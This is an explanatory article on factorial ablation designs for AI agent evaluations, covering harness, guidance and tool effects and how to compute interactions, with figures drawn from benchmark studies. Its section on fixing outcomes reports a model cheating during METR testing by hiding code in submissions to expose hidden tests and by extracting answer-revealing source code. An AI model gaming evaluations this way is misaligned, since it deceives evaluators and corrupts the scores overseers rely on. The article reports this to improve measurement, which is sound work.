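# Ablation designs for agent capability studies: crossing model, guidance and tool access, and reading the interactions

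## What an agent evaluation measures

An agent evaluation tests an AI system on tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a program or working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again until it finishes or its budget runs out. Its score depends on the model, the software around the model, what the agent knows about the task beforehand and the tools it may use. To find out how much each matters, researchers run the same tasks under several combinations of settings and compare the scores.

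The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning tests for AI, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026. The report gives OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest test. Most of the gap comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember from one move to the next.

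### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by playing. Its percentage score reflects how few actions it needs compared with a human, not the share of games it wins. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, defines the score for each completed level as the square of the ratio between the number of actions a median human player needed and the number the agent needed, up to a cap. If the human took 10 actions, an agent that took 20 earns 25% for that level, and one that took 100 earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over games. The "semi-private" set behind the Astra results has 55 games.

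The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model keeps only the notes it has written from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows too long (compaction).

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% score is from a run at "max" effort and the 99.9% score from one at "high". ARC Prize ran both harnesses at all six effort levels, so they can be compared at equal effort. The last column here is calculated by subtraction.

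| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness adds about 36 points at max effort and about 80 at low effort, so its effect depends on the effort level. The effect of effort also depends on the harness. Moving from "none" to "max" adds 27.5 points under the Standard harness but only 1.9 under the Provider Adapter, where the score has almost no room left to rise. Unexpectedly, the model did worse with low effort than with none. The table gives one score per combination and no margin of error, so it is hard to tell whether that dip is real or due to chance.

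Each of these is Astra's score under particular settings. The Standard harness is for comparing models under one shared interface, while the Provider Adapter is for finding out how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. Comparing scores across the two is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many outlets, including The Next Web itself, did this within days, setting Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter beside the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still an enormous jump but a smaller one. Readers need to know the settings behind a score to tell which other scores it can be compared with.

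A harness also doesn't help equally on every task. When the benchmark launched, *ARC-AGI-3* reported tests of harnesses that researchers had built with a few of the public games in mind. One of these harnesses raised the score of Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness, so an average over the two games would not describe the harness's effect on either.

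ARC Prize worried at the time that a score could partly reflect human problem-solving built into the harness. In a later reply, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings open to every user of a model, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". Not everyone reports them, and reporting practices are still unsettled. In early 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking for comments on draft guidance, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

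### Tasks, runs and checkers

Suppose an agent's task is to read a file with a year of orders from a shop and name the month with the most money refunded. The correct answer is March, and the checker is a few lines of code that compare the agent's final answer with "March". The scaffold (another word for the harness described above) sends the question to the model, passes any code the model writes to an interpreter, returns the output and stops the loop after, say, 30 steps.

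One attempt is a run, and runs under identical settings are repeats. A language model's output can vary between repeats, so a single run is weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds. If seven of ten repeats give correct answers, the best estimate of the success probability is 0.7 for this model in this scaffold on this task. On a harder file, the same agent might succeed one time in ten. A benchmark score is usually an average of such probabilities over tasks, which hides how much they differ. Three tasks with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have the same average as three tasks at 0.5 each. More repeats make the estimate for the shop file more precise, but estimating performance on files the agent has not seen requires more tasks.

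Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. It calls a run a "trial" and a checker a "grader". The score also depends on the number of attempts allowed. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 87.5% chance of at least one success in three tries. Evaluators call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of tries, and readers can easily mistake a higher pass@3 score for evidence of a better model.

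Checkers can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had planned, but the checker marked it as a failure. In another benchmark, some tasks asked for a script without naming the file path that the tests expected, so an agent could do the work correctly and still fail. When a score moves after a change of settings, a few of the runs are worth reading, because the change may have made the agent more capable or may only have made its answers fit the checker.

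### Elicitation and ablation

People change an agent's settings for two different purposes. One is elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools, scaffold or budget to bring out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several candidate answers, an agent scaffold, and groups of model copies that criticise one another. AISI cares about elicitation because a weak setup can make a dangerous model look harmless. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

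An ablation takes a component away from a system, or adds one, to see how much the score changes. The aim is an explanation rather than a high score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) sits somewhere between the two. Five weeks before Astra appeared, the company looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol played the games so badly. It found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, and that it dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game afresh on each move, with less and less of its past in view. OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the dropping of messages with compaction, and the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. (Those games are easier than the semi-private ones, so the 38.3% does not compare directly with official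 scores either.)

The two scores cannot show how many of the 25 points came from retained reasoning and how many from compaction, because one score has both changes off and the other has both on. Separating the effects needs two more scores, one for each change alone. Compaction may do little for a model whose reasoning has been discarded, but help a lot when there is reasoning to condense.

An older study has a related gap. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to estimate how much further work on a finished model could raise its abilities. It used 195 fairly easy tasks. With a basic scaffold, the raw GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of tasks, while the version that OpenAI had trained further and released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then kept that version and improved the scaffold, first with a chat format, then with more tools, and then with a second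 model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the score to 38%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, and METR did not count the rise from 30% as statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did worse than the basic one, so adding to a scaffold can also lower the score.

The numbers are now out of date, and METR thought they might be too high or too low. It had kept some groups of tasks only if an earlier agent had solved at least one of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The order of the steps matters more here, because METR never ran the action-picking model without the extra tools. That model might have contributed more or less in a simpler scaffold. METR did run the same four scaffolds with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, so part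 of the study crosses model with scaffold, although most of the tuning had gone into the GPT-4 agents.

### Three uses of the same table

Suppose there are now many tasks like the one with the shop file. In each file, some dates put the day first and others the month first, so the agent can misread them. The experimenter can vary guidance, the information or instruction that bears on the task, by giving or withholding a hint about the dates. The experimenter can also vary tool access, the set of actions the agent may take, by letting it run code or not. Two settings with two values each make four combinations. The success rates below are invented.

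| | No code execution | Code execution |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 20% | 40% |
| Hint | 30% | 80% |

Such numbers have a plausible explanation. An agent with code but no hint adds up the refunds correctly but puts many of them in the wrong month. The hint warns an agent about this trap, but without code it still has to sum hundreds of rows unaided. Only an agent with both the hint and code overcomes both problems.

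What should a researcher report from this table? It depends on why they ran the study.

Someone who wants to know what causes success needs to compare scores between cells. Code execution adds 20 points without a hint and 50 points with one. These differences can't be calculated without the low-scoring cells, which is a good reason to include them.

Someone who wants to know the highest performance an agent can reach will look at the 80%, and the 20% in the corner hardly matters. In guidelines written for this purpose, also in 2024, METR tells evaluators to use the strongest version of the agent they have and to repair failures that have an obvious general fix, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions. Failures that come from bad reasoning stay in the score unless work on a separate set of practice tasks has fixed them. METR called the guidelines informed guesses because it had not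 yet carried out a full evaluation using them. Choosing the best cell after seeing the results also tends to overstate the agent's performance, a problem that has its own remedies.

The remaining use is to estimate what different people could achieve with the model. AISI treats this as one purpose of elicitation experiments, since malicious actors differ in prompting skill, knowledge of the field and the computing power they can pay for. Here each cell stands for a kind of user. A programmer who has never seen the shop's records has a 40% success rate, and a bookkeeper who knows about the dates but cannot run code has a 30% success rate. The expected rate for a whole population is the average of the cells, weighted by each kind of user's share of the population. If 60% of users have neither the hint nor the ability to run code, 30% can run code but lack the hint and 10% have both, the expected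 success rate is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 80, or 32%. A plain average of the four cells would give 42.5%, but it assumes equal numbers of each kind of user, which is probably not true of any real population.

All three uses raise the question of whether tools help as much without guidance as with it. If they did, a researcher could measure the gain from code execution alone and the gain from the hint alone, add both to the baseline, and predict the score with both. In the invented table, that prediction is 20 + 20 + 10, or 50%, but the agent with both reaches 80%.

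## Model, guidance and tool access as experimental factors

The 30 extra points in the invented table are interpretable only if the hint and code execution can be changed independently, and in practice they often can't. A hint also makes the prompt longer. Code execution adds a tool description, a format for calling the tool and output that the model has to read. Researchers call each setting they vary a factor and its values levels. A good definition of a factor lets someone else change its level without changing anything else.

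### The model

A name such as "GPT-5" is too vague to define a level of the model factor. The definition needs the exact version, the reasoning setting and the sampling settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. A study can compare two versions at the same settings or one version at two settings. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking off and on. Huang set the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it, but the thinking version had to run under the provider's own settings, so the comparison did not completely isolate the effect of thinking. Repeats can also differ at temperature 0. Across the whole study, three repeats disagreed in 6.6% of the combinations of task, condition and model.

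Swapping one company's model for another's can change more than the model. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that one provider's safety filter may block a prompt that another lets through, and the result looks like incompetence. OpenAI's interface rejects some types of tool parameter that Google's accepts, so the tools may need rewriting too. Models without built-in tool calling write their calls as text, which the scaffold has to parse. Whether a call with a stray comma runs or is recorded as a failure then depends on how strict the parser is.

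These details can reverse a ranking. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran several benchmarks through one shared scaffold and compared the results with the scores from each benchmark's own software. On a set of database tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3% under the shared scaffold, apparently because a structured format for tool calls prevented many parsing failures. On customer-service tasks for a retailer, GPT-4o led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% with the benchmark's own software but trailed it by 28.7% to 55.7% under the shared scaffold. The models are old, and the two scaffolds differ in too many ways to show what caused the reversal. Still, a study that crosses models with tools should run every model through the same scaffold and parser. If a provider's filter is unavoidable, the level of the model factor is the model as served by that provider.

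### Guidance

Guidance comes in degrees. For the shop file in the earlier example, the agent might get only the question. At the next level, it also gets a description of the input, namely that some dates put the month first. A further level adds named subtasks, such as standardising the dates, adding up refunds by month and comparing the totals. An expert plan could also state which rows use which format and how to convert them. If the plan told the agent to take special care over the spring months, it would start to give away the answer, which is March.

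Security benchmarks have ladders of this kind. In *CyberGym* (2025), the agent has to write an input that crashes a vulnerable program but not the repaired version. At level 0, it gets the program's source code. Level 1 adds a description of the bug, level 2 adds the crash report that a known solution produces, and level 3 adds the repair. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1, on the grounds that the crash report and the repair each leak part of the solution.

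Whether information is a leak depends on which ability the researcher wants to measure. At the first level, the web tasks in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) give the agent only the address of a site. The next level also names the vulnerable pages, and the one after that adds the type of vulnerability on each. Naming the pages is a leak in a test of search, but it lets a researcher measure separately how well the agent exploits a weakness once it has been found. A simple check for leakage is to give the agent the guidance and withhold the input. If an agent that has never seen the shop's file names March much more often than one time in twelve, the guidance contains the answer.

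Ladders like these are cumulative, so the step from level 2 to level 3 in *CyberGym* measures only what the repair adds for an agent that already has the description and the crash report. More guidance doesn't always raise the score. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) gave eight models 40 security tasks, both whole and broken into subtasks. With subtasks, Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 7.5% to 15.0%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 17.5% to 15.0%, a difference of one task.

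The wording of guidance is another variable. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) tests "skills", which are reusable files of instructions for a type of task. It compares no skill, the original file and four rewrites, which range from general principles to a checklist. The rewrites draw on a fixed list of the original's content, and an audit checks them for omissions and additions, but they still differ in length, order and emphasis.

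Another approach is to swap parts of the guidance. In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026), a correct procedure raised Qwen-14B's accuracy on logic problems by 17 points from a base of 57%. The same procedure under a different name added 16 points, while a different procedure under the original name added 1, so the gain depended on the procedure's content rather than its name. But a misleading version of the procedure added 15 points, which makes it doubtful that the model gained by following correct steps.

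Guidance also takes up room, and a long prompt can distract a model whatever it contains. The remedy is a comparison text of the same length with nothing useful in it. Write S₀ for the score without extra text, S_G for the score with guidance and S_L for the score with the length-matched text. The total effect then splits in two:

S_G − S₀ = (S_L − S₀) + (S_G − S_L)

The first bracket is the effect of adding that much text, and the second is the effect of the guidance's content. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026) separates these effects for 31 public skills on web-development projects. The comparison text was a skill for an unrelated technology, within 5% of the same length. Many skills come with extra files, which Yang and Fan put in the agent's workspace instead of the prompt so that the lengths could match. The figures are average percentage-point changes in success within two attempts.

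| Model | Total effect | Effect of length | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Yang and Fan conclude that length distracts the first two models and content misleads the other two. The evidence for distraction is fairly good, since both length effects are clearly below zero. The evidence for misleading content is weaker. GPT-5.1's total effect has a 95% interval from −3.4 to +0.5, and a content effect of about one point is small relative to the width of that interval.

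The comparison text can itself do harm. Huang compared a data-science skill with instructions for setting up office supplies, matched to within 1% of the skill's length. The models passed 68.3% of tasks with no skill, 67.5% with the relevant skill and 66.9% with the office-supply instructions, and none of these differences is distinguishable from zero. Huang calls the text "a control, not a harmless placebo", because unrelated instructions can still change what a model does. A condition with no extra text is therefore worth keeping too, and it is closer to what most users would run.

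### Tools

To define tool access, a researcher has to list the actions the agent may take, give the exact descriptions the model receives and state what "off" means. The last is the easiest to overlook, and it can change whether the tool appears to help or hurt. For example, switching off a calculator could mean removing it from the prompt, telling the model not to use it, or leaving it in place but making it return nothing useful.

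In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested several versions on school-level arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored as follows.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no tool | 90.7% |
| Prompt in the tool-calling format, no tool | 86.8% |
| Calculator that returns only a placeholder | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 76.6% |

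The model scores 14 points lower with the working calculator than with no tool, but 28 points higher than with the broken one. The comparison with no tool is the one a user needs when deciding whether to install the calculator. The comparison with the broken calculator isolates the value of the calculator's output for a model that is already calling it, although a broken tool may mislead a model in ways that having no tool would not. The loss also depends on the task, since the same model lost less than a point by using tools on questions that require searching and combining documents. It is a small, older model, and a stronger one may handle the calling format better.

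Telling the model not to use a tool has its own problem, because a model trained to work with tools may have little practice working without them. The clearest way to turn a tool off is usually to remove it and its description from the prompt, since this matches what a user without the tool would have.

Which tool descriptions an agent sees, and in what order, can also affect its score. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing. It gave them 158 additional tools that do common jobs directly, connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to other software. By default, a filter showed the agent only the tools relevant to the application in use, in alphabetical order. With this setup and a limit of 15 steps, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 20.5% of tasks. Its score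 fell to 15.5% when it was shown all 158 descriptions, and rose to 22.7% when the filter was kept but the order was shuffled.

The drop in success with the full tool list is more credible than the gain from shuffling it. The drop came entirely from the 250 tasks where the researchers had judged that a tool would help (24.9% to 18.0%), which fits their explanation that the long list made the model less inclined to use tools. Shuffling raised success from 9.9% to 18.0%, or about nine extra tasks, on the 111 tasks where no tool was supposed to help, but hardly changed it on the other 250. Jia and colleagues suggest that the order of the descriptions may hint at other strategies. The gain could equally be chance, as results varied enough between runs that they averaged three for the main comparison. Either way, the definition of the factor should include the list and its order. Showing all the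 tools also changed both the number of choices and the length of the prompt at once.

### Changes that come bundled

Even carefully defined settings can be hard to separate, for example when guidance mentions a tool the agent lacks. If the hint for the shop file reads "use Python to convert the dates", an agent without code execution can't follow it and may waste steps trying. The hint will then appear to work only with the tool, but that interaction comes from the wording. "Some dates put the month first" gives the same fact and makes sense in all four cells. Guidance purely about operating a tool, such as how to phrase a search, has no sensible version without the tool. It is better treated as part of the tool, with separate levels for the tool alone and the tool with instructions.

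A tool can also supply the same information as the guidance. An agent that can run code might list every date in the file, notice one with a 17 in the month's position and work out the problem unaided, so the hint would add little. This interaction is real, but it comes from overlapping information and doesn't mean the agent is bad at combining hints with code. *CyberGym* has a similar overlap, since the agent can submit trial inputs and see whether they crash the program, while level 2 gives it a crash report from the start. To test whether overlap is the cause, a researcher can remove the shared information from the tool, for instance by blocking the one web page that contains the hint, and see whether the hint becomes useful again.

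Budgets are the most common bundled change. An agent may have a limit on steps, time or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and tools change how much it can do within each limit. In an example from Jia and colleagues, installing an extension in a code editor took at least four steps through the screen but only one with a tool. An agent with tools can therefore do more within a limit of 15 steps. If tools helped only by saving steps, their advantage should shrink when the limit rises to 50.

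| Model | Step limit | Screen only | Screen and tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 15 | 8.3% | 20.4% | 12.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 50 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 12.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15 | 30.2% | 35.3% | 5.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 15 | 11.4% | 15.8% | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50 | 13.9% | 14.8% | 0.9 |

o3's gain from tools stays the same, so saving steps cannot fully explain it. Most of Qwen2.5-VL's gain disappears. A study with only the 15-step limit would have shown that tools help both models, but not that much of Qwen's gain may depend on the limit.

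A token limit can instead put the agent with tools at a disadvantage. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) collects public reports that put the tool descriptions for a setup with four servers at 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. A scaffold that resends 20,000 tokens of descriptions at each of 50 steps uses a million tokens on them. If the limit is 2.5 million tokens and counts resent text, the descriptions take up 40% of it. Guidance has the same effect on a smaller scale.

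No single limit is fair in every respect. A study of what users can get for a fixed price should hold cost equal across cells, while a study of what an agent can do at all should set limits high enough that few runs reach them. Both should report the share of runs that hit a limit in each cell, because a large difference between cells is a sign that the budget contributes to the measured effect.

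### Offering a tool and using it

When tool access is a factor, the agent can call the tool but does not have to. The effect of offering the tool is the difference in results between all runs with the tool available and all runs without it, whether or not the agent called it. Medical trials likewise count patients in the group they were assigned to, even if they never took the drug.

A tool can change the result even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, first with no tool and then with a related tool that could not help. Overall accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. When asked for the name of an instrument, for example, it correctly answered "anemometer" without a tool, but with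 a tool for looking up current weather, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models were almost unaffected, and the study used single questions, not long agent tasks. Adding a one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's accuracy to 64.4%, so the harm from offering the tool depended heavily on the guidance.

Comparing runs that used a tool with runs that didn't is a misleading way to measure the tool's effect, because the agent may use the tool mostly on hard tasks, or only when it already has a good plan. Jia and colleagues report that a higher "tool invocation rate" goes with higher accuracy. But their rate counts only tasks that the agent completed successfully, either with a tool where one would help or without one where none would. More successes therefore tend to raise both numbers, so the correlation is partly a result of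 how the rate is defined.

A better estimate divides the effect of offering the tool by the share of runs in which the agent used it. If offering search adds 10 points and the agent searches in half its runs, then searching adds 20 points in those runs. The calculation assumes that a tool has no effect unless the agent calls it. It fails for Flash-Lite, where dividing a loss of 76 points by a share of 0.078 gives an impossible loss of 974 points.

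Conversely, an agent sometimes calls a tool and gains nothing from it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked what a glove in a photograph was made of. It wrote code that only displayed the same photograph again, and then answered. The study covered two such image-reading agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. Of the problems that each solved with tools, 93.2% and 96.0% respectively were also solved by at least one of two alternatives, the same agent told not to write code or a separate model trained without tools. Tools may still have helped, because a tool that raised the chance of success on a problem from 60% to 95% would leave plenty of overlap, and two alternatives have two chances to get it right. But the overlap does show that a correct answer after a tool call is poor evidence that the call mattered.

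### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full log of a run: the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and what they returned. Researchers can use it to check whether the agent received and used the tool or guidance being tested. For a tool, it helps to count separately the runs where the prompt listed it, where the agent called it and where the call returned valid output. Checking whether the answer drew on that output takes closer reading. For guidance, *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) compares skills with transcripts to separate the instructions that agents follow, skip or adapt from the steps that agents come up with themselves.

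Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 security tasks. They had set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model, but one developer's models hardly used it. A comparison of high and low reasoning on those models might have found no effect only because the setting barely changed how much they reasoned. Another model, which the researchers call B4, refused to take part in at least 30% of its attempts. It refused mostly through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Scoring counts each refused attempt as a failure, but a refusal doesn't show whether B4 could have solved the task.

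A failed run may therefore reflect a lack of ability, a refusal or a software fault. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) records both calls to nonexistent tools and errors while a tool is running, and for most models these errors are associated with lower success. Calling a nonexistent tool is normally the model's mistake. An error after a correctly written call suggests a software fault, especially if every model gets it on the same task. The surest test is to replay a known solution through the same tools. If the solution fails, the task is broken in that cell.

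Once the fault is fixed, every cell that could have been affected needs a rerun. Rerunning only the failures gives those cells a second attempt that the others did not get. Deleting the failures similarly removes bad results from the cells with tools and leaves the cells without tools unchanged.

### Fixing the outcome in advance

Researchers also have to decide what counts as success before they see the scores. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these runs.

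| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting those runs as failures may understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the work without cheating.

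This matters for tool studies because tools can give agents new ways to cheat. Suppose that, in the invented table, the checker's file was on the same machine as the agent, and 30 of the 80 points scored with both the hint and code came from runs where the agent opened the file and read "March". Counting those runs as failures lowers the score to 50%. Code execution then adds 20 points with or without the hint, so the apparent interaction was an effect of the scoring.

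The best protection against cheating is to keep the answers where no tool can reach them. The plan should also state, before the first run, how to score cheating, refusals, timeouts and software faults, and which submission counts. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* counts only the final submission, so an agent that finds a working input and then submits a different one fails. If the rule for scoring cheating is debatable, the results for all cells can be calculated under each version of the rule. Cells that differ only in guidance need this as much as cells that differ in tools, because METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can also influence how often a model cheats.

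## Main effects, simple effects and interactions

A simple effect is the change in success from switching one factor while the others stay at stated levels. In the shop example, code execution has a simple effect of 20 points without the hint and 50 points with it. The stated levels are part of the result, because code execution adds 50 points only when the agent has the hint.

### Two factors

Let y₀₀ be the success rate with neither code nor the hint, y₁₀ the rate with code alone, y₀₁ the rate with the hint alone, and y₁₁ the rate with both. The invented rates were 20%, 40%, 30% and 80%, respectively.

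simple effect of code without the hint = y₁₀ − y₀₀ = 40 − 20 = 20

simple effect of code with the hint = y₁₁ − y₀₁ = 80 − 30 = 50

The main effect of code is the average of its simple effects, and the interaction is the difference between them.

main effect of code = (20 + 50) / 2 = 35

interaction = (y₁₁ − y₀₁) − (y₁₀ − y₀₀) = 50 − 20 = 30

The interaction is the same when calculated from the hint's effect. The hint adds 10 points without code and 40 with it, which is again a difference of 30. So "the hint makes code more useful" and "code makes the hint more useful" describe the same four numbers, and which one helps the other can't be determined from them. The earlier prediction of 50% was also off by these 30 points, because it only added the separate gains to the baseline.

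If the interaction is zero, the simple effects are equal and the main effect describes every agent in the table. Here one kind of agent gains 20 points and the other gains 50, so the main effect of 35 doesn't describe either.

In a 2 × 2 table, the two main effects always add up to the total gain from going from neither setting to both. Here, 35 + 25 = 80 − 20 = 60. This holds however strongly the factors interact, so it doesn't show that they work independently.

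### A study with eight cells

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) uses a full factorial design with three tools. The agent has to translate a textbook theorem into a statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can check statements and proofs. It does not have to prove the theorem. The study uses 400 theorems, 100 each from real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model in all eight cells.

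The translator (T) gets a draft from Herald, a small model trained on Lean. Compiler feedback (F) runs Lean on the agent's current version and returns any error messages. Search (S) looks up names in Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions, and can also search the web. The agent has up to 24 steps, and only the list of tools in its prompt changes between cells.

A translation counts as faithful if it compiles and if two language models, GPT-5.2 itself and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both give it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original meaning. The scores are needed because a translation can compile and still change the meaning. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives the example of a theorem that any nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent's translation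 compiled, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions, and the translated statement is false.

In the earlier study, a Lean expert reviewed 138 translations that the judges had accepted and agreed with them on 135. However, the expert could see the judges' scores and did not review any rejected translations. These are the results for all eight cells.

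| Tools available | Faithful | Compiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 26.25% |
| Translator | 24.50% | 30.25% |
| Search | 33.00% | 45.50% |
| Translator, search | 36.00% | 50.00% |
| Feedback | 61.25% | 91.50% |
| Translator, feedback | 58.75% | 93.50% |
| Feedback, search | 62.00% | 87.25% |
| Translator, feedback, search | 60.50% | 89.50% |

### Effects with three factors

With three factors, each has four simple effects, one for every combination of the other two. For search, they are as follows.

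| Other tools | Faithful without search | Faithful with search | Simple effect of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 33.00% | +13.25 |
| Translator | 24.50% | 36.00% | +11.50 |
| Feedback | 61.25% | 62.00% | +0.75 |
| Translator, feedback | 58.75% | 60.50% | +1.75 |

The main effect of search is the average of the last column, +6.8 points. It is quicker to subtract the average of the four cells without search (41.1%) from the average of the four with it (47.9%). The same calculation gives 60.6 − 28.3 = +32.3 points for feedback and 44.9 − 44.0 = +0.9 for the translator.

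A two-way interaction is now an average over the levels of the third factor. Without feedback, search adds (13.25 + 11.50) / 2, or 12.4 points. With feedback, it adds (0.75 + 1.75) / 2, or 1.25. The F × S interaction is the difference, −11.1 points. (An appendix to the paper gives −11.6, which doesn't match the paper's table of rates.) For the translator, the averages are +3.9 points without feedback and −2.0 with it, so F × T is −5.9. S × T is −0.4.

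The three-way interaction measures whether a two-way interaction itself depends on the third factor. F × S is 0.75 − 13.25 = −12.5 without the translator and 1.75 − 11.50 = −9.75 with it. The three-way interaction is the difference between these, +2.75 points. In symbols, with the subscripts in the order T, F, S:

T × F × S = y₁₁₁ − y₁₁₀ − y₁₀₁ − y₀₁₁ + y₁₀₀ + y₀₁₀ + y₀₀₁ − y₀₀₀

Starting from F × T or S × T gives the same number. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) likewise builds an effect of any order as the difference between two effects one order lower.

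To find a cell's sign for an interaction, multiply the signs of the factors involved, where a factor counts as plus if it is on and minus if it is off. For F × S, cells with both tools or neither get a plus, and cells with only one get a minus. Every effect compares the half of the cells with a plus to the half with a minus, which is how *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) defines factorial effects.

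That definition applies to a single unit before any averaging. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) applies it to 96 lawyers, each with eight potential outcomes and therefore seven effects. It also applies to a single theorem. Suppose the agent fails on a theorem without feedback or search, but succeeds with either or both. If success is scored as 1 and failure as 0, the interaction for that theorem is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The study's F × S figure is the average of these values over all 400 theorems and both settings of the translator.

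An average effect near zero can result from many changes in opposite directions that nearly cancel out. In *Beyond Compilation*, which repeats the eight cells on 227 statements, adding search to an agent with feedback produced 30 new faithful translations and lost 25, a net gain of 5. Search may help on some statements and hurt on others, but the model's output also varies between attempts, so comparing single attempts would show gains and losses even if search had no effect. Separating these two explanations would require repeated attempts at each statement.

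### Halved interactions and regression coefficients

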